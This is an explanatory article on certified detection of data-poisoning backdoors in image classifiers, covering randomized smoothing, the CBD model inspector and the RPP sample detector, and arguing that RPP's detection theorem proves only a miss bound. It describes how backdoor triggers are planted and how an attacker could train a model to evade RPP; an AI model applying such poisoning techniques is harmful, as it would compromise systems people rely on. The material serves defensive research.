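# Certified detection of poisoned training samples by measuring prediction shifts under Gaussian noise

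## Poisoned training data and what Gaussian noise can prove about a classifier

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning classifier give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier behaves normally on other inputs. In the data-poisoning form of the attack, the attacker only supplies some of the training examples, and whoever trains the classifier on them unknowingly builds in the backdoor. Attackers often have this opportunity because, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, dataset builders collect much of their material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web.

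One defence is to find the poisoned samples and remove them before the final training run. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) in *RPP* to try to do this. The method adds random noise to each training sample and measures how much the classifier's predicted probabilities change. A trigger strong enough to force a prediction should also keep it stable under noise, so the samples whose probabilities change least are suspect. Lin and colleagues also give a condition under which they claim detection is certain, based on the mathematics of older work on using noise to prove properties of classifiers.

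### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose a company collects photographs of traffic signs. An attacker takes a few stop signs, pastes a small yellow square on each, labels them "speed limit" and slips them into the collection. The square is the only feature that connects these images to their label. Networks readily learn simple patterns, so a network trained on this collection learns that the square means "speed limit". Anyone can then make it classify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking a yellow square on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a classifier with a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a test on clean images would have given its owner little reason for suspicion.

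Here "speed limit" is the target class, the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. An image is a list of numbers x, the trigger is a change δ, and the triggered image is x + δ. The size of the trigger is the Euclidean norm of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, and doing the same to a 3 × 3 patch is a change of size 3.

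Four rates describe the contest between attacker and defender.

- The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the trained model assigns to the target class.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags.

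An attack can succeed with very few poisoned samples. In experiments on handwritten digits, with nine of the ten classes short of images, Lin and colleagues got an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% with a poisoning rate of 0.3% and triggers of size 0.8 or more. With smaller triggers at the same poisoning rate, the ASR dropped to around 20%. An attacker who wants a fainter trigger generally needs more poisoned samples.

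A low poisoning rate also means that most of the samples a detector flags can be clean, even when its TPR is high and its FPR is low. If 30 of 10,000 training samples are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% catches 28 or 29 of them but also flags about 500 clean samples, so only about one flagged sample in twenty is poisoned. Losing those clean samples may be acceptable when clean data are plentiful, but it is more harmful for a class with only a handful of images.

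### Who can do what

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker may know roughly how the dataset divides among its classes and exactly how RPP scores a sample. The attacker may also choose the trigger, the number of poisoned samples and their labels, but cannot control the training procedure or the finished model. The attacker also cannot access the calibration set, a small collection of trusted clean samples that the defender keeps separate. The threat model excludes attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

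The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, including the poisoned samples, and then needs only the model's output probabilities. This model must have learned the backdoor, because otherwise the yellow square will not keep its prediction steady when noise is added.

This attacker is weaker than the one Gu and colleagues considered, who trains the model for the victim and can change the training procedure. The restriction is still realistic. Goldblum and colleagues report that Chen and co-workers, also in 2017, planted backdoors without any access to training and with significantly fewer poisoned examples. The clean calibration set is the more demanding assumption, because someone has to verify those samples when the data come from untrusted sources.

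### Randomised smoothing

The mathematics comes from work on a different threat, adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes a small change to one particular input so that a classifier trained on clean data gets it wrong. A backdoor trigger instead works on almost any input, because the model has learned to respond to it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from an arbitrary classifier f. To classify an input x, they make many copies of x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every coordinate of each copy, and run f on each noisy copy. g returns the class that f returns most often.

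The reward is a guarantee. Suppose that under noise the leading class has probability at least p_A, and every other class has probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value of t for which that probability is p. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64.

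The result holds for any f, including a neural network of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues could therefore use it to certify a classifier on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. For 49% of the test images, the classifier's answer was correct and provably stayed correct under any change of size below 0.5. On their pixel scale, a change of size 1.0 could be one pixel altered by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels altered by 8 levels each.

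The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 28 in Euclidean norm, while the certified radii are mostly around 1 or less. But almost all of that movement is perpendicular to the attacker's change. Along the direction of the change, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, and the guarantee depends on the ratio of the change's size to σ.

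### The Gaussian shift inequality

Behind the certified radius stands a simpler statement about one class at a time, and it is the piece that work on backdoor detection borrows. Let p be the probability of some class at x, averaged over the noise. Move the input a distance r in any direction. The noise-averaged probability of that class at the new place then lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

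The proof, which Cohen and colleagues give in full, takes three steps.

The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. If A is the set of inputs that f assigns to the class, then p is the share of the cloud inside A. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The shape of A is unknown, so we need to find the worst shape it could have. At a point z, the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant). This ratio depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance.

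Let H be the half of space that the cloud is moving away from, bounded by a flat boundary at right angles to δ and placed so that H holds the same share p of the original cloud as A. The density ratio is at most some value t inside H and above t outside it. Since A and H hold equal shares of the original cloud, A must make up outside H whatever it lacks inside, and the ratio is higher there. A therefore holds at least as much of the moved cloud as H does. This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart.

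The last step is to compute the share of the moved cloud that lies in H. Along the direction of the move, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the boundary of H is at σΦ⁻¹(p), measured from x. After the centre moves forward by r, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ standard deviations from the new centre. The share of the moved cloud in H is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is the lower bound. A half-space on the opposite side, which the cloud moves into, gives the upper bound in the same way.

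If a class has a noise-averaged probability of 0.9, the noise level σ is 0.5 and the input moves by r = 0.25, then r/σ = 0.5 and the new probability is at least Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or 0.78. The same calculation limits what a backdoor trigger can do. If the model assigns noisy copies of a clean image to the attacker's target class 5% of the time, any trigger of size σ or less can raise that share to at most Φ(−1.64 + 1), or 26%, as long as the model stays the same.

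The certified radius R is the distance at which the lower bound on the leading class's probability meets the upper bound on a rival's. Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about f, because a classifier could have learned a half-space as its decision region.

RPP works with the probabilities that a network outputs, whereas the argument so far concerned a classifier that names a single class. The argument still applies, because the lemma also covers classifiers that answer at random. An output of 0.7 can be treated as naming the class 70% of the time, which leaves the average over noise unchanged. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) handles such outputs by limiting the slope instead. It shows that with σ = 1 a noise-averaged probability can change by at most √(2/π), about 0.8, per unit of distance. In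 the first example above, that limit alone would give a floor of 0.50, while the shift inequality gives 0.78.

The inequality bounds only averages over noise. The network's output on the exact image x, with no noise added, or on any single noisy copy can still change abruptly over a tiny distance. An argument that mixes noise-free and noise-averaged probabilities therefore needs a further assumption to connect them.

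The average also has to be estimated by sampling, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify a radius with at most a 0.1% chance of error, and a single ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Using fewer copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all of 100 copies agree, one can conclude at the same confidence only that p is at least 0.93, which certifies a radius of about 1.5σ. A radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies in perfect agreement. The theorem holds for any network, but a network trained without noisy images may classify them badly, in which case p is low and little can be certified. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy images.

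### Three different jobs

The same mathematics turns up in guarantees of three kinds, and people easily take one for another.

Randomised smoothing, as described above, guarantees that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the input. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) and *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extend this guarantee to poisoned training data by adding noise to the training set as well, so that small enough tampering cannot change a prediction. These methods do not identify the poisoned samples, and the prediction they certify can be wrong. If the yellow square on a stop sign keeps the prediction at "speed limit" with 99% probability under noise, the certificate will guarantee that wrong prediction over a large radius around the image.

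CBD, an earlier certified detector that partly inspired Lin and colleagues, inspects a trained classifier and determines only whether the model as a whole is backdoored. A correct result may keep the owner from deploying a backdoored model, but it doesn't show which of perhaps 50,000 training images to delete.

RPP is meant to flag individual training samples. Lin and colleagues claim that it is certain to detect triggers larger than some radius. A smoothing certificate covers only changes smaller than some radius, and reversing the inequality in its proof does not prove their claim.

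Flagging samples also requires a cut-off for when a prediction is too steady, which the shift inequality does not provide. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off at a low-ranking score from the trusted clean samples. A new clean sample's score is equally likely to land at any rank among theirs, so it falls at or below the cut-off only about as often as the user is willing to tolerate.

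## The first detection guarantee, for whole models rather than samples

A company that downloads a trained classifier usually receives only the network, not the training images, and may not see a triggered input until an attacker uses one. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first detector with a guarantee for this situation. RPP takes its form from CBD, which already combined a statistic based on Gaussian noise, a threshold from clean calibration, a detectability condition and a bound on false alarms. Unlike RPP, which tests individual samples, CBD gives one verdict on a whole classifier.

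The inspector has the classifier and a small set of clean labelled images, but no trustworthy classifier for the same task, since anyone who had one would use it instead. The attacker may control the entire training process, unlike in RPP. CBD can allow this because its detectability condition depends only on how the finished classifier behaves. Like RPP, CBD does not cover attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

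### The local dominant probability

Xiang and colleagues hold that any practical trigger must still work when the input is noisy and must be small enough to escape notice. Their statistic, the local dominant probability (LDP), responds to triggers that have both properties.

To compute it for a classifier with K classes, the inspector picks one clean image from each class, making sure that the classifier labels it correctly. Call these images x₁ to x_K. The inspector then makes many noisy copies of each image (1,024 in the experiments) and records what share of the copies the classifier assigns to each class. This gives a list of K shares, p(x_k), for each image. The LDP is the largest entry in the average of these lists:

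s = max over classes of (1/K) · (p(x₁) + … + p(x_K)).

Suppose a classifier recognizes four kinds of traffic sign, and we test it on noisy copies of one image of each kind. If 94% of the copies of each image keep their own label and the rest spread evenly over the other three classes, every entry of the average is 0.25, the lowest value the LDP can have with four classes. If the classifier instead has a backdoor that targets "speed limit", and 60% of the noisy copies of the other three images come out as "speed limit", the entry for that class rises to (3 × 0.60 + 0.94)/4, or about 0.69.

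A backdoor affects these images even though none of them carries the trigger, because the trigger is small relative to the noise. With σ = 1.14, a trigger of size 0.75 shifts the cloud of noisy copies by only two thirds of a standard deviation, so the clouds around the clean and triggered images overlap heavily. If the classifier assigns nearly all of the triggered image's cloud to the target class, it must also assign a good part of the clean image's cloud to that class.

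Real benign classifiers have LDPs well above the ideal value of 1/K. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of about 0.44 for benign models on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with ten classes, where 1/K is 0.1. This is partly because they choose σ by raising the noise until clean models assign, on average, less than 10% of the noisy copies to the correct class, which is no better than chance for ten classes. At that level, the LDP largely reflects which class a model defaults to when noise obscures the image. Too much noise can push even a benign model's LDP towards 1.

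A model might also favor a class simply because its training set had more examples of it. Xiang and colleagues tested this on SVHN by training 20 benign models on 3,000 images per class and another 20 with 4,400 extra images in one randomly chosen class. The average LDPs were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference well within chance. But the largest class in that test was only about 2.5 times the size of the others, while Lin and colleagues study datasets whose largest class is up to 200 times the size of the smallest.

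### A threshold from shadow models

The inspector still needs a threshold above which an LDP is suspicious. Since there are no trusted classifiers to compare with, the inspector uses the clean images to train N small benign "shadow" models with the same architecture as the suspect one. Their LDPs form the calibration set. With N = 100 and a significance level of α = 0.05, CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model's LDP is above the 95th-smallest value in this set.

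Shadow models are poor stand-ins for real ones, because they learn from far less data. In the experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the inspector had 5,000 images for training them. Some shadow models end up with very large LDPs, and these push the threshold up, so that CBD misses backdoored models. Xiang and colleagues therefore add an optional adjustment that treats the m largest scores as outliers. The threshold, written s* below, becomes the score of rank

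N − m − ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋,

counted from the smallest, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With m = 20 it is the 76th-smallest of the 100 scores instead of the 95th.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if a shadow model is at least as likely as a real benign model to have an LDP above any given value. Xiang and colleagues support this assumption by proving that, in a simplified two-class problem, moving the decision boundary further from its best position raises the expected LDP. The LDPs measured on all four of their datasets also fit the assumption, but neither the proof nor the measurements show that it will hold for a new model.

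### From trigger robustness to certain detection

The detectability condition follows from the Gaussian shift inequality. Suppose the suspect classifier has a backdoor with target class t. For each of the K images, the trigger robustness is the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to t when the trigger is added before the noise. Let π be the smallest trigger robustness among the K images, and let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of them.

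1. Removing the trigger from an image moves its cloud of noisy copies back by at most Δ. By the shift inequality, the share assigned to t around the clean image is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ).
2. This floor holds for each of the K images, so it also holds for their average.
3. The LDP is the largest entry of that average, so it is at least as large as the entry for t.

If the floor is above the threshold s*, the LDP is above it too and CBD must raise an alarm. Solving for the trigger size gives the condition

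Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*)).

Both π and the shares around the clean images are averages over noise, so the shift inequality applies to them without any further assumption about the classifier's output on a noise-free image.

Xiang and colleagues' rule selected σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10. If π = 0.95 and s* = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so detection is guaranteed for triggers with a norm of up to 1.14 × 1.645, or about 1.87. A trigger with a norm of 0.75 has an LDP of at least 0.84. For a norm of 3, the lower bound drops to 0.16, which is below the threshold, so detection is no longer guaranteed. The limit shrinks to 0.96 if the trigger is less robust (π = 0.8, with s* still 0.5), and to 1.28 if the threshold is higher (s* = 0.7, with π still 0.95).

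So for a given robustness π, smaller triggers are easier to certify. But Xiang and colleagues found that π sometimes rises with trigger size, perhaps because an image's ordinary features interfere with learning a very faint trigger. A somewhat larger trigger can then be easier to certify than a smaller one that the network learned badly.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so CBD may well detect an attack that fails it. The shift inequality assumes the worst possible shape for the classifier's decision region. The proof also combines the lowest robustness with the largest trigger size, although these may come from different images. A single image on which the trigger fails under noise can lower π enough to remove the certificate, even if the other images would raise the LDP far above the threshold. A backdoor that works only on some classes loses the certificate for the same reason.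 Averaging a separate lower bound for each image would give a tighter condition.

An inspector cannot check the condition for a suspect model, because π and Δ depend on a trigger the inspector has never seen. But the inspector can map the region of trigger sizes and robustness values within which an attack would be certain to set off the alarm. If there is no alarm, any backdoor in the model must have a trigger that is too large or not robust enough to fall within that region. This guarantee assumes exact averages over noise. CBD estimates them from 1,024 copies per image and does not allow for sampling error, which has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points for each share, so it could miss attacks close to the edge of the region.

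### How many attacks the guarantee covered

Researchers who plant the backdoors do know π and Δ, so they can calculate the share of their attacks that satisfy the condition. Xiang and colleagues call this share the certified true-positive rate (TPR). It should never be higher than the empirical TPR, the share of backdoored models that CBD detects, and a large gap between the two means that the condition is much stricter than necessary.

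They ran 50 attacks on each of four datasets: GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (200 classes of photographs). Each attack had a random target class and a random trigger of size 0.75 or less. A change of size 0.75 spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image alters each colour value by only about 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Purely random patterns were too hard to learn on CIFAR-10, so they used a chessboard pattern of random strength there. They kept only models with an attack success rate of at least 90% and a loss of clean accuracy of at most 2%, and replaced attacks that fell short. They then repeated the experiment with triggers of size 0.75 to 1.5.

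| Dataset | Certified TPR, size up to 0.75 | Empirical TPR, size up to 0.75 | FPR, size up to 0.75 | Certified TPR, size 0.75–1.5 | Empirical TPR, size 0.75–1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 84% |

CBD detected every attack that satisfied the condition, as the theorem requires. The rates are optimistic because they are the best Xiang and colleagues obtained over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, which an inspector would have to choose without seeing the attacks. The rates were lowest on TinyImageNet. It has 200 classes, so π is the minimum over 200 images and a single weak case is more likely, which may explain part of the gap.

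These attacks also used high poisoning rates, from 7.8% to 15.3%, whereas 0.3% was enough for Lin and colleagues on handwritten digits. Xiang and colleagues needed such rates because networks often failed to learn their faint random triggers from fewer poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 they also tried rates as low as 2.3%. Many of those attacks failed, but CBD detected the successful ones with high accuracy.

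The guarantee covers fewer models when the trigger is a more familiar type. With m = 20, CBD detected 90% of GTSRB models whose trigger was a small noisy patch like those in BadNets, but could certify only 15% of them. For a faint chessboard pattern on the same dataset, the figures were 95% and 85%. The patch covers 2 × 2 pixels but changes them strongly, so its Euclidean norm is large. Xiang and colleagues list this gap as a limitation.

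They also argue that overly large triggers matter less because simpler detectors, or a person looking at the images, may easily reveal them. That is reasonable when someone has the images, but CBD's inspector has neither the training set nor any triggered input. Someone could miss a large trigger, such as the yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, until it was in use. For these triggers, the inspector has to rely on the empirical detection rate, which is not guaranteed.

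### What it costs to discard outliers

Discarding the largest calibration scores lowers the threshold, so CBD detects more backdoored models and certifies more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. The nominal significance level α does not reflect this increase, because it stays at 0.05 in all the settings below.

The false-positive rate (FPR) depends on which shadow models the inspector trained, so the theorem bounds its distribution. Under the assumption about shadow models, the FPR is no larger, in the same probabilistic sense, than a random variable with distribution Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l = ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋. This variable takes values between 0 and 1 and has mean (m + l + 1)/(N + 1).

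With N = 100 and nothing discarded, the mean is 6/101, or about 6%, close to the level the user asked for. It rises to about 15% with m = 10 and to 24.8% with m = 20, where the distribution is Beta(25, 76). If the inspector keeps discarding a fifth of the shadow models, training more of them does not help, because the bound approaches 24%.

These figures are upper bounds on the FPR, and the actual rate can be much lower. On GTSRB and SVHN, CBD raised no false alarms in the comparison with familiar triggers, even with m = 20. That would happen if well-trained benign models had much lower LDPs than the shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the FPR was 0% with nothing discarded, 20% with m = 10 and 25% with m = 20. Discarding also raised the TPR from 50% to 75% for patch triggers and from 45% to 60% for triggers blended faintly into the whole image. Whether the higher TPR justifies the extra false alarms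 depends on what happens to a rejected model, but an inspector who chose α = 0.05 would probably not expect to reject one benign model in four.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a rule for choosing m from the calibration scores alone, by discarding those unusually far above the median. This rule would discard 16% of the scores on GTSRB but only 1% on CIFAR-10. The high FPR on CIFAR-10 therefore came from discarding far more scores than that.

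The false alarms also affect the comparison with other detectors. Averaged over three trigger types and three datasets, CBD with m = 20 had a TPR of 88.9%, against 82.8% for K-Arm, a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger. But K-Arm's threshold was set to give an FPR of 5% on every dataset, which requires benign models that an inspector would not have. When Xiang and colleagues set the threshold on the LDP in the same way, the average TPR was 89.4%. The LDP separates backdoored models from benign ones well, and much of the difficulty is in setting a threshold without real benign models.

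Training one shadow model took 31 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 41 minutes for TinyImageNet, so the 50 used for TinyImageNet took about 34 hours on a single graphics card. On the three smaller datasets, 10 shadow models gave broadly similar detection rates to 100, although a small calibration set is more likely to be unrepresentative by chance.

### Model inspection since CBD

Later work has questioned both properties that CBD needs in a trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) objects that certified robustness through smoothing covers only very small triggers. The objection concerns methods that protect predictions, such as those of Wang and colleagues and Weber and colleagues, but CBD has a similar weakness because its condition also limits the trigger's size relative to σ.

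CBD's other weak point is triggers that are not robust to noise. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio classifiers, points out that detectors looking for unusually stable predictions can miss triggers that do not survive strong disturbance. One such attack uses the echo of a particular room as its trigger and stops working when the acoustics change. The criticism is aimed at detectors that disturb individual inputs, but CBD has a similar limit. If a trigger fails under Gaussian noise, its π is low and CBD certifies nothing. Xiang and colleagues themselves found that CBD could not detect WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly.

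*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a reason to think that an attacker cannot easily combine a small trigger with stable predictions. If a classifier's prediction stays the same under any change up to some size, both around a clean image and around its triggered version, then the trigger must be larger than that size. Otherwise each image would lie within the other's stable zone and both would get the same label. This is a noise-free counterpart of CBD's reasoning, in which a small trigger with a large π forces the target class into the neighbourhood of clean images.

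Other methods for inspecting models give up the guarantee in favour of speed or wider coverage. *Model X-ray* (2024) reports that the decision boundaries of backdoored classifiers have lower entropy, meaning that the classes share the space less evenly. This resembles one class dominating the LDP. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random noise only to a network's head, the final part that turns internal features into class scores, and looks for a class with an abnormal response. It needs no clean images or shadow models.

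Lin and colleagues kept CBD's guarantee but applied it to individual training samples instead of whole models. They adapted CBD's list of class probabilities to score each sample, and replaced the shadow models with clean samples scored by a single preliminary model. Calibration then takes much less computation, but CBD's proof does not automatically apply to individual samples. That proof derives a lower bound on the target class's share around a clean image, and the bound weakens as the trigger grows. In comparing the two methods, Lin and colleagues instead describe CBD as deriving an upper bound on the response to a trigger.

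## What a guarantee of detecting a poisoned sample requires

CBD raises an alarm when its statistic is high, so Xiang and colleagues could prove detection by showing that the statistic must be at least a certain value. RPP flags a sample when its score is low, so a proof of detection has to show that the score of a triggered image is at most the threshold. The theorem that Lin and colleagues present as their guarantee relies instead on a lower bound on the score. It proves that RPP must miss triggers below a certain size, but it does not prove that RPP detects larger ones.

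Neither this criticism nor the alternative condition further down comes from a published source, so readers may want to check the steps for themselves.

To score an image z, RPP compares the model's output probabilities at z with its output at a noisy copy of z, and finds the class whose probability changed most. The score is the average size of that change:

S(z) = average over ε of max over k of |p_k(z) − p_k(z + ε)|.

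Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A score of 0 means noise changes nothing. A score near 1 means noise usually moves the model from one confident answer to another. RPP flags the sample if the score is at or below a threshold q. The definition averages over all possible noise, but in practice RPP estimates this average from three noisy copies.

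### Theorem 5.1

The theorem concerns a clean image x, a trigger δ and a target class t. It uses three quantities:

- p is the probability that the model gives to the target class on the triggered image x + δ, with no noise added.
- p̄ is an upper bound on the average probability of the target class when noise is added to the clean image x.
- ζ is an upper bound on the score of the triggered image, S(x + δ).

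According to the theorem, RPP is guaranteed to detect the triggered sample if

‖δ‖ ≥ R, where R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

The theorem also relies on Assumption A.1, that noise lowers the target class's probability on the triggered image. The threshold q does not appear in the theorem's statement. Lin and colleagues later use q as their estimate of ζ because they cannot find ζ directly.

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.99, p̄ = 0.05 and the threshold ζ is 0.10. Then p − ζ is 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64, so R is about 2.87. By the theorem, RPP should detect every trigger with a norm of 2.87 or more.

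The main text describes R in two incompatible ways. Lin and colleagues first call it a lower bound on the trigger size "necessary to detect the poisoned sample", which is all the proof supports. In the next sentence, they say detection is guaranteed for any trigger at least that large.

### What the proof establishes

The argument has three steps.

1. The Gaussian shift inequality limits how much the trigger can raise the noise-averaged probability of the target class. That average is at most p̄ around the clean image, so around the triggered image it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ). The average around the triggered image is the trigger robustness, π.
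2. The score is at least as large as the average change in the target class's own probability, which is at least p − π. The score is therefore at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ).
3. By the definition of ζ, the score is also at most ζ. Combining the two bounds and solving for the norm gives ‖δ‖ ≥ R.

Step 3 infers a large trigger from a low score. With the threshold in place of ζ, the proof shows that if RPP detects the sample, the trigger's norm is at least R, so RPP misses every trigger with a norm below R. The theorem is the converse, that RPP detects every trigger with a norm of R or more, and nothing in the three steps supports it.

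The table shows what the shift inequality allows in the example.

| Trigger norm | Highest possible π | Lowest possible score | Result at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.73 | certain miss |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.35 | certain miss |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.08 | detection possible |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | detection possible |

A trigger with a norm of 1 has a score of at least 0.73, so RPP certainly misses it. For a norm of 3.5, the score could be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 1. The only upper bound on the score in the proof is ζ, which is an assumption.

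Appendix D, where Lin and colleagues compare their theorem with CBD's, suggests how the mistake may have arisen. They observe that both proofs give lower bounds, CBD's on its statistic and theirs on the RPP score, and they treat the two results as guarantees for different detection criteria. But CBD raises an alarm when its statistic is high, whereas RPP raises one when its score is low. A lower bound can therefore prove detection in CBD but only a miss in RPP.

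A proof of detection would need to assume that noise lowers the target class's probability only a little. Assumption A.1 does not help, because under it noise lowers this probability with no limit on how far. The lower bound on the score holds without A.1, since the average of |p − v| is at least p minus the average of v, whatever values v takes.

Lin and colleagues describe A.1 as a common assumption, citing Cohen and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues as examples. But the theorems in both cited papers compare only noise-averaged probabilities, so they don't need it. The assumption seems to hold in practice. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, at least 99.6% of triggered test images satisfied it for each of four attacks, at every level of class imbalance. This is good evidence for A.1, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem follows from it.

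### A large trigger that escapes

One can easily construct a model for which a trigger larger than R escapes detection. With the values of the example and a trigger of norm 3.5, the model could give the target class a probability of 0.99 on every image within a distance of 1 from the triggered image, and close to 0 on all other images. The clean image is 3.5 away from the triggered image, so it keeps its own label.

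Noise with σ = 1 moves a 32 × 32 colour image by about 55 in Euclidean norm, so almost none of the noisy copies of the triggered image land in a ball of radius 1. Under noise, the target class's probability falls from 0.99 to almost 0, which gives a score of about 0.99. RPP fails to detect the sample even though the trigger's norm is well above 2.87.

The value p̄ = 0.05 is now larger than necessary, because noisy copies of the clean image also hardly ever land in the ball, and a smaller p̄ would raise R above 3.5. A small change to the model makes 0.05 exact. The modified model also assigns the target class to every image beyond a flat boundary that lies 1.645 from the clean image, on the side facing away from the trigger. That region receives 5% of the clean image's noisy copies but fewer than one in a million of the triggered image's, so the score barely changes. On average, noise still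 lowers the target class's probability, as A.1 requires.

The example does break the definition of ζ, since 0.10 is not an upper bound on a score of 0.99. But requiring ζ to be a true upper bound leaves the theorem with little content. If ζ is no higher than the threshold, then the sample's score is at or below the threshold by assumption, so RPP detects the sample regardless of the trigger's size or the value of R. If ζ is higher than the threshold, a score of at most ζ may still be too high for RPP to flag.

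Ordinary training probably does not produce such a small target region. In tests on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, between 77% and 98% of triggered images were still classified as the target class after noise was added. But an attacker can make the region smaller by supplying noisy triggered images with their original labels, which train the model to ignore the trigger when noise is present.

Lin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, preparing a fifth of the attacker's samples this way. RPP's true-positive rate was 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. For the ordinary BadNets attack, the rates were 98.5% and 83.3%.

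### When R would be the right boundary

R works exactly as Lin and colleagues want for a model that assigns probability 1 to its predicted class at every input and whose target class occupies a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the trigger. The shift inequality then holds with equality, and the triggered image's score is exactly 1 − π. This score is at or below the threshold exactly when the trigger's norm is at least R, which is 2.93 if p = 1 and the other values stay the same.

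A region of any other shape with the same p̄ has a trigger robustness at most that high, so its score is at least as large. R is therefore the size at which detection becomes possible in the most favourable case, whereas a guarantee has to hold even in the least favourable case.

Lin and colleagues also make a practical argument that a trigger above a certain size gives the attacker a high attack success rate (ASR) with little poisoning, and that RPP can then reliably tell poisoned samples from clean ones. This is plausible, since larger triggers are presumably easier to learn firmly. The results below are from an experiment on handwritten digits, with 0.3% of the data poisoned and the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest.

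| Trigger norm | ASR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The TPR rises steadily with trigger size, which supports using size as a rule of thumb, but the same figures are hard to reconcile with a guarantee. Most of the other tests on digits used σ = 0.1. If this one did too, a trigger with a norm of 4 is 40 times σ, far above any realistic value of R, and by the theorem RPP should have detected every sample with that trigger. It missed one in eight, even though the backdoor worked every time. Some of the misses may have come from estimating the scores with only a few noisy copies.

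The other half of the practical argument is that triggers smaller than R do not matter, because attacks using them mostly fail. Lin and colleagues tested this with nine attacks on digits, using triggers of norm below 0.8 and again poisoning 0.3% of the data, and the ASR ranged from 13.8% to 55.1%. They add that no defence is necessary when the ASR is below 50%. That threshold seems too high for the traffic-sign example, where an attack that works on 40% of stop signs would still be dangerous.

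The experiment also used 0.8 in place of R, with no sign that R was close to 0.8. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can poison more samples. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR stayed above 90% for triggers of norm below 0.8. RPP still detected 99.7% of the poisoned samples when the data were balanced, so 0.8 is not a limit on detection either.

The valid part of the proof suggests why these small triggers were detectable. If σ was 1 and the threshold was near 0.5, a trigger with a norm of 0.8 can have a low enough score only if the model already assigns noisy copies of the clean image to the target class with an average probability of at least 20%. The backdoor must therefore have also changed predictions near clean images. CBD tests for the same effect when it inspects a whole model.

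*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Lin and colleagues in 2026. The version prepared for the journal still contains the theorem in this form, and the appendix on CBD does not address the direction of the inequality. The limitations section restricts the guarantee to the stated assumptions and threat model, but this doesn't resolve whether the conclusion follows from those assumptions.

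### The upper limit on trigger size

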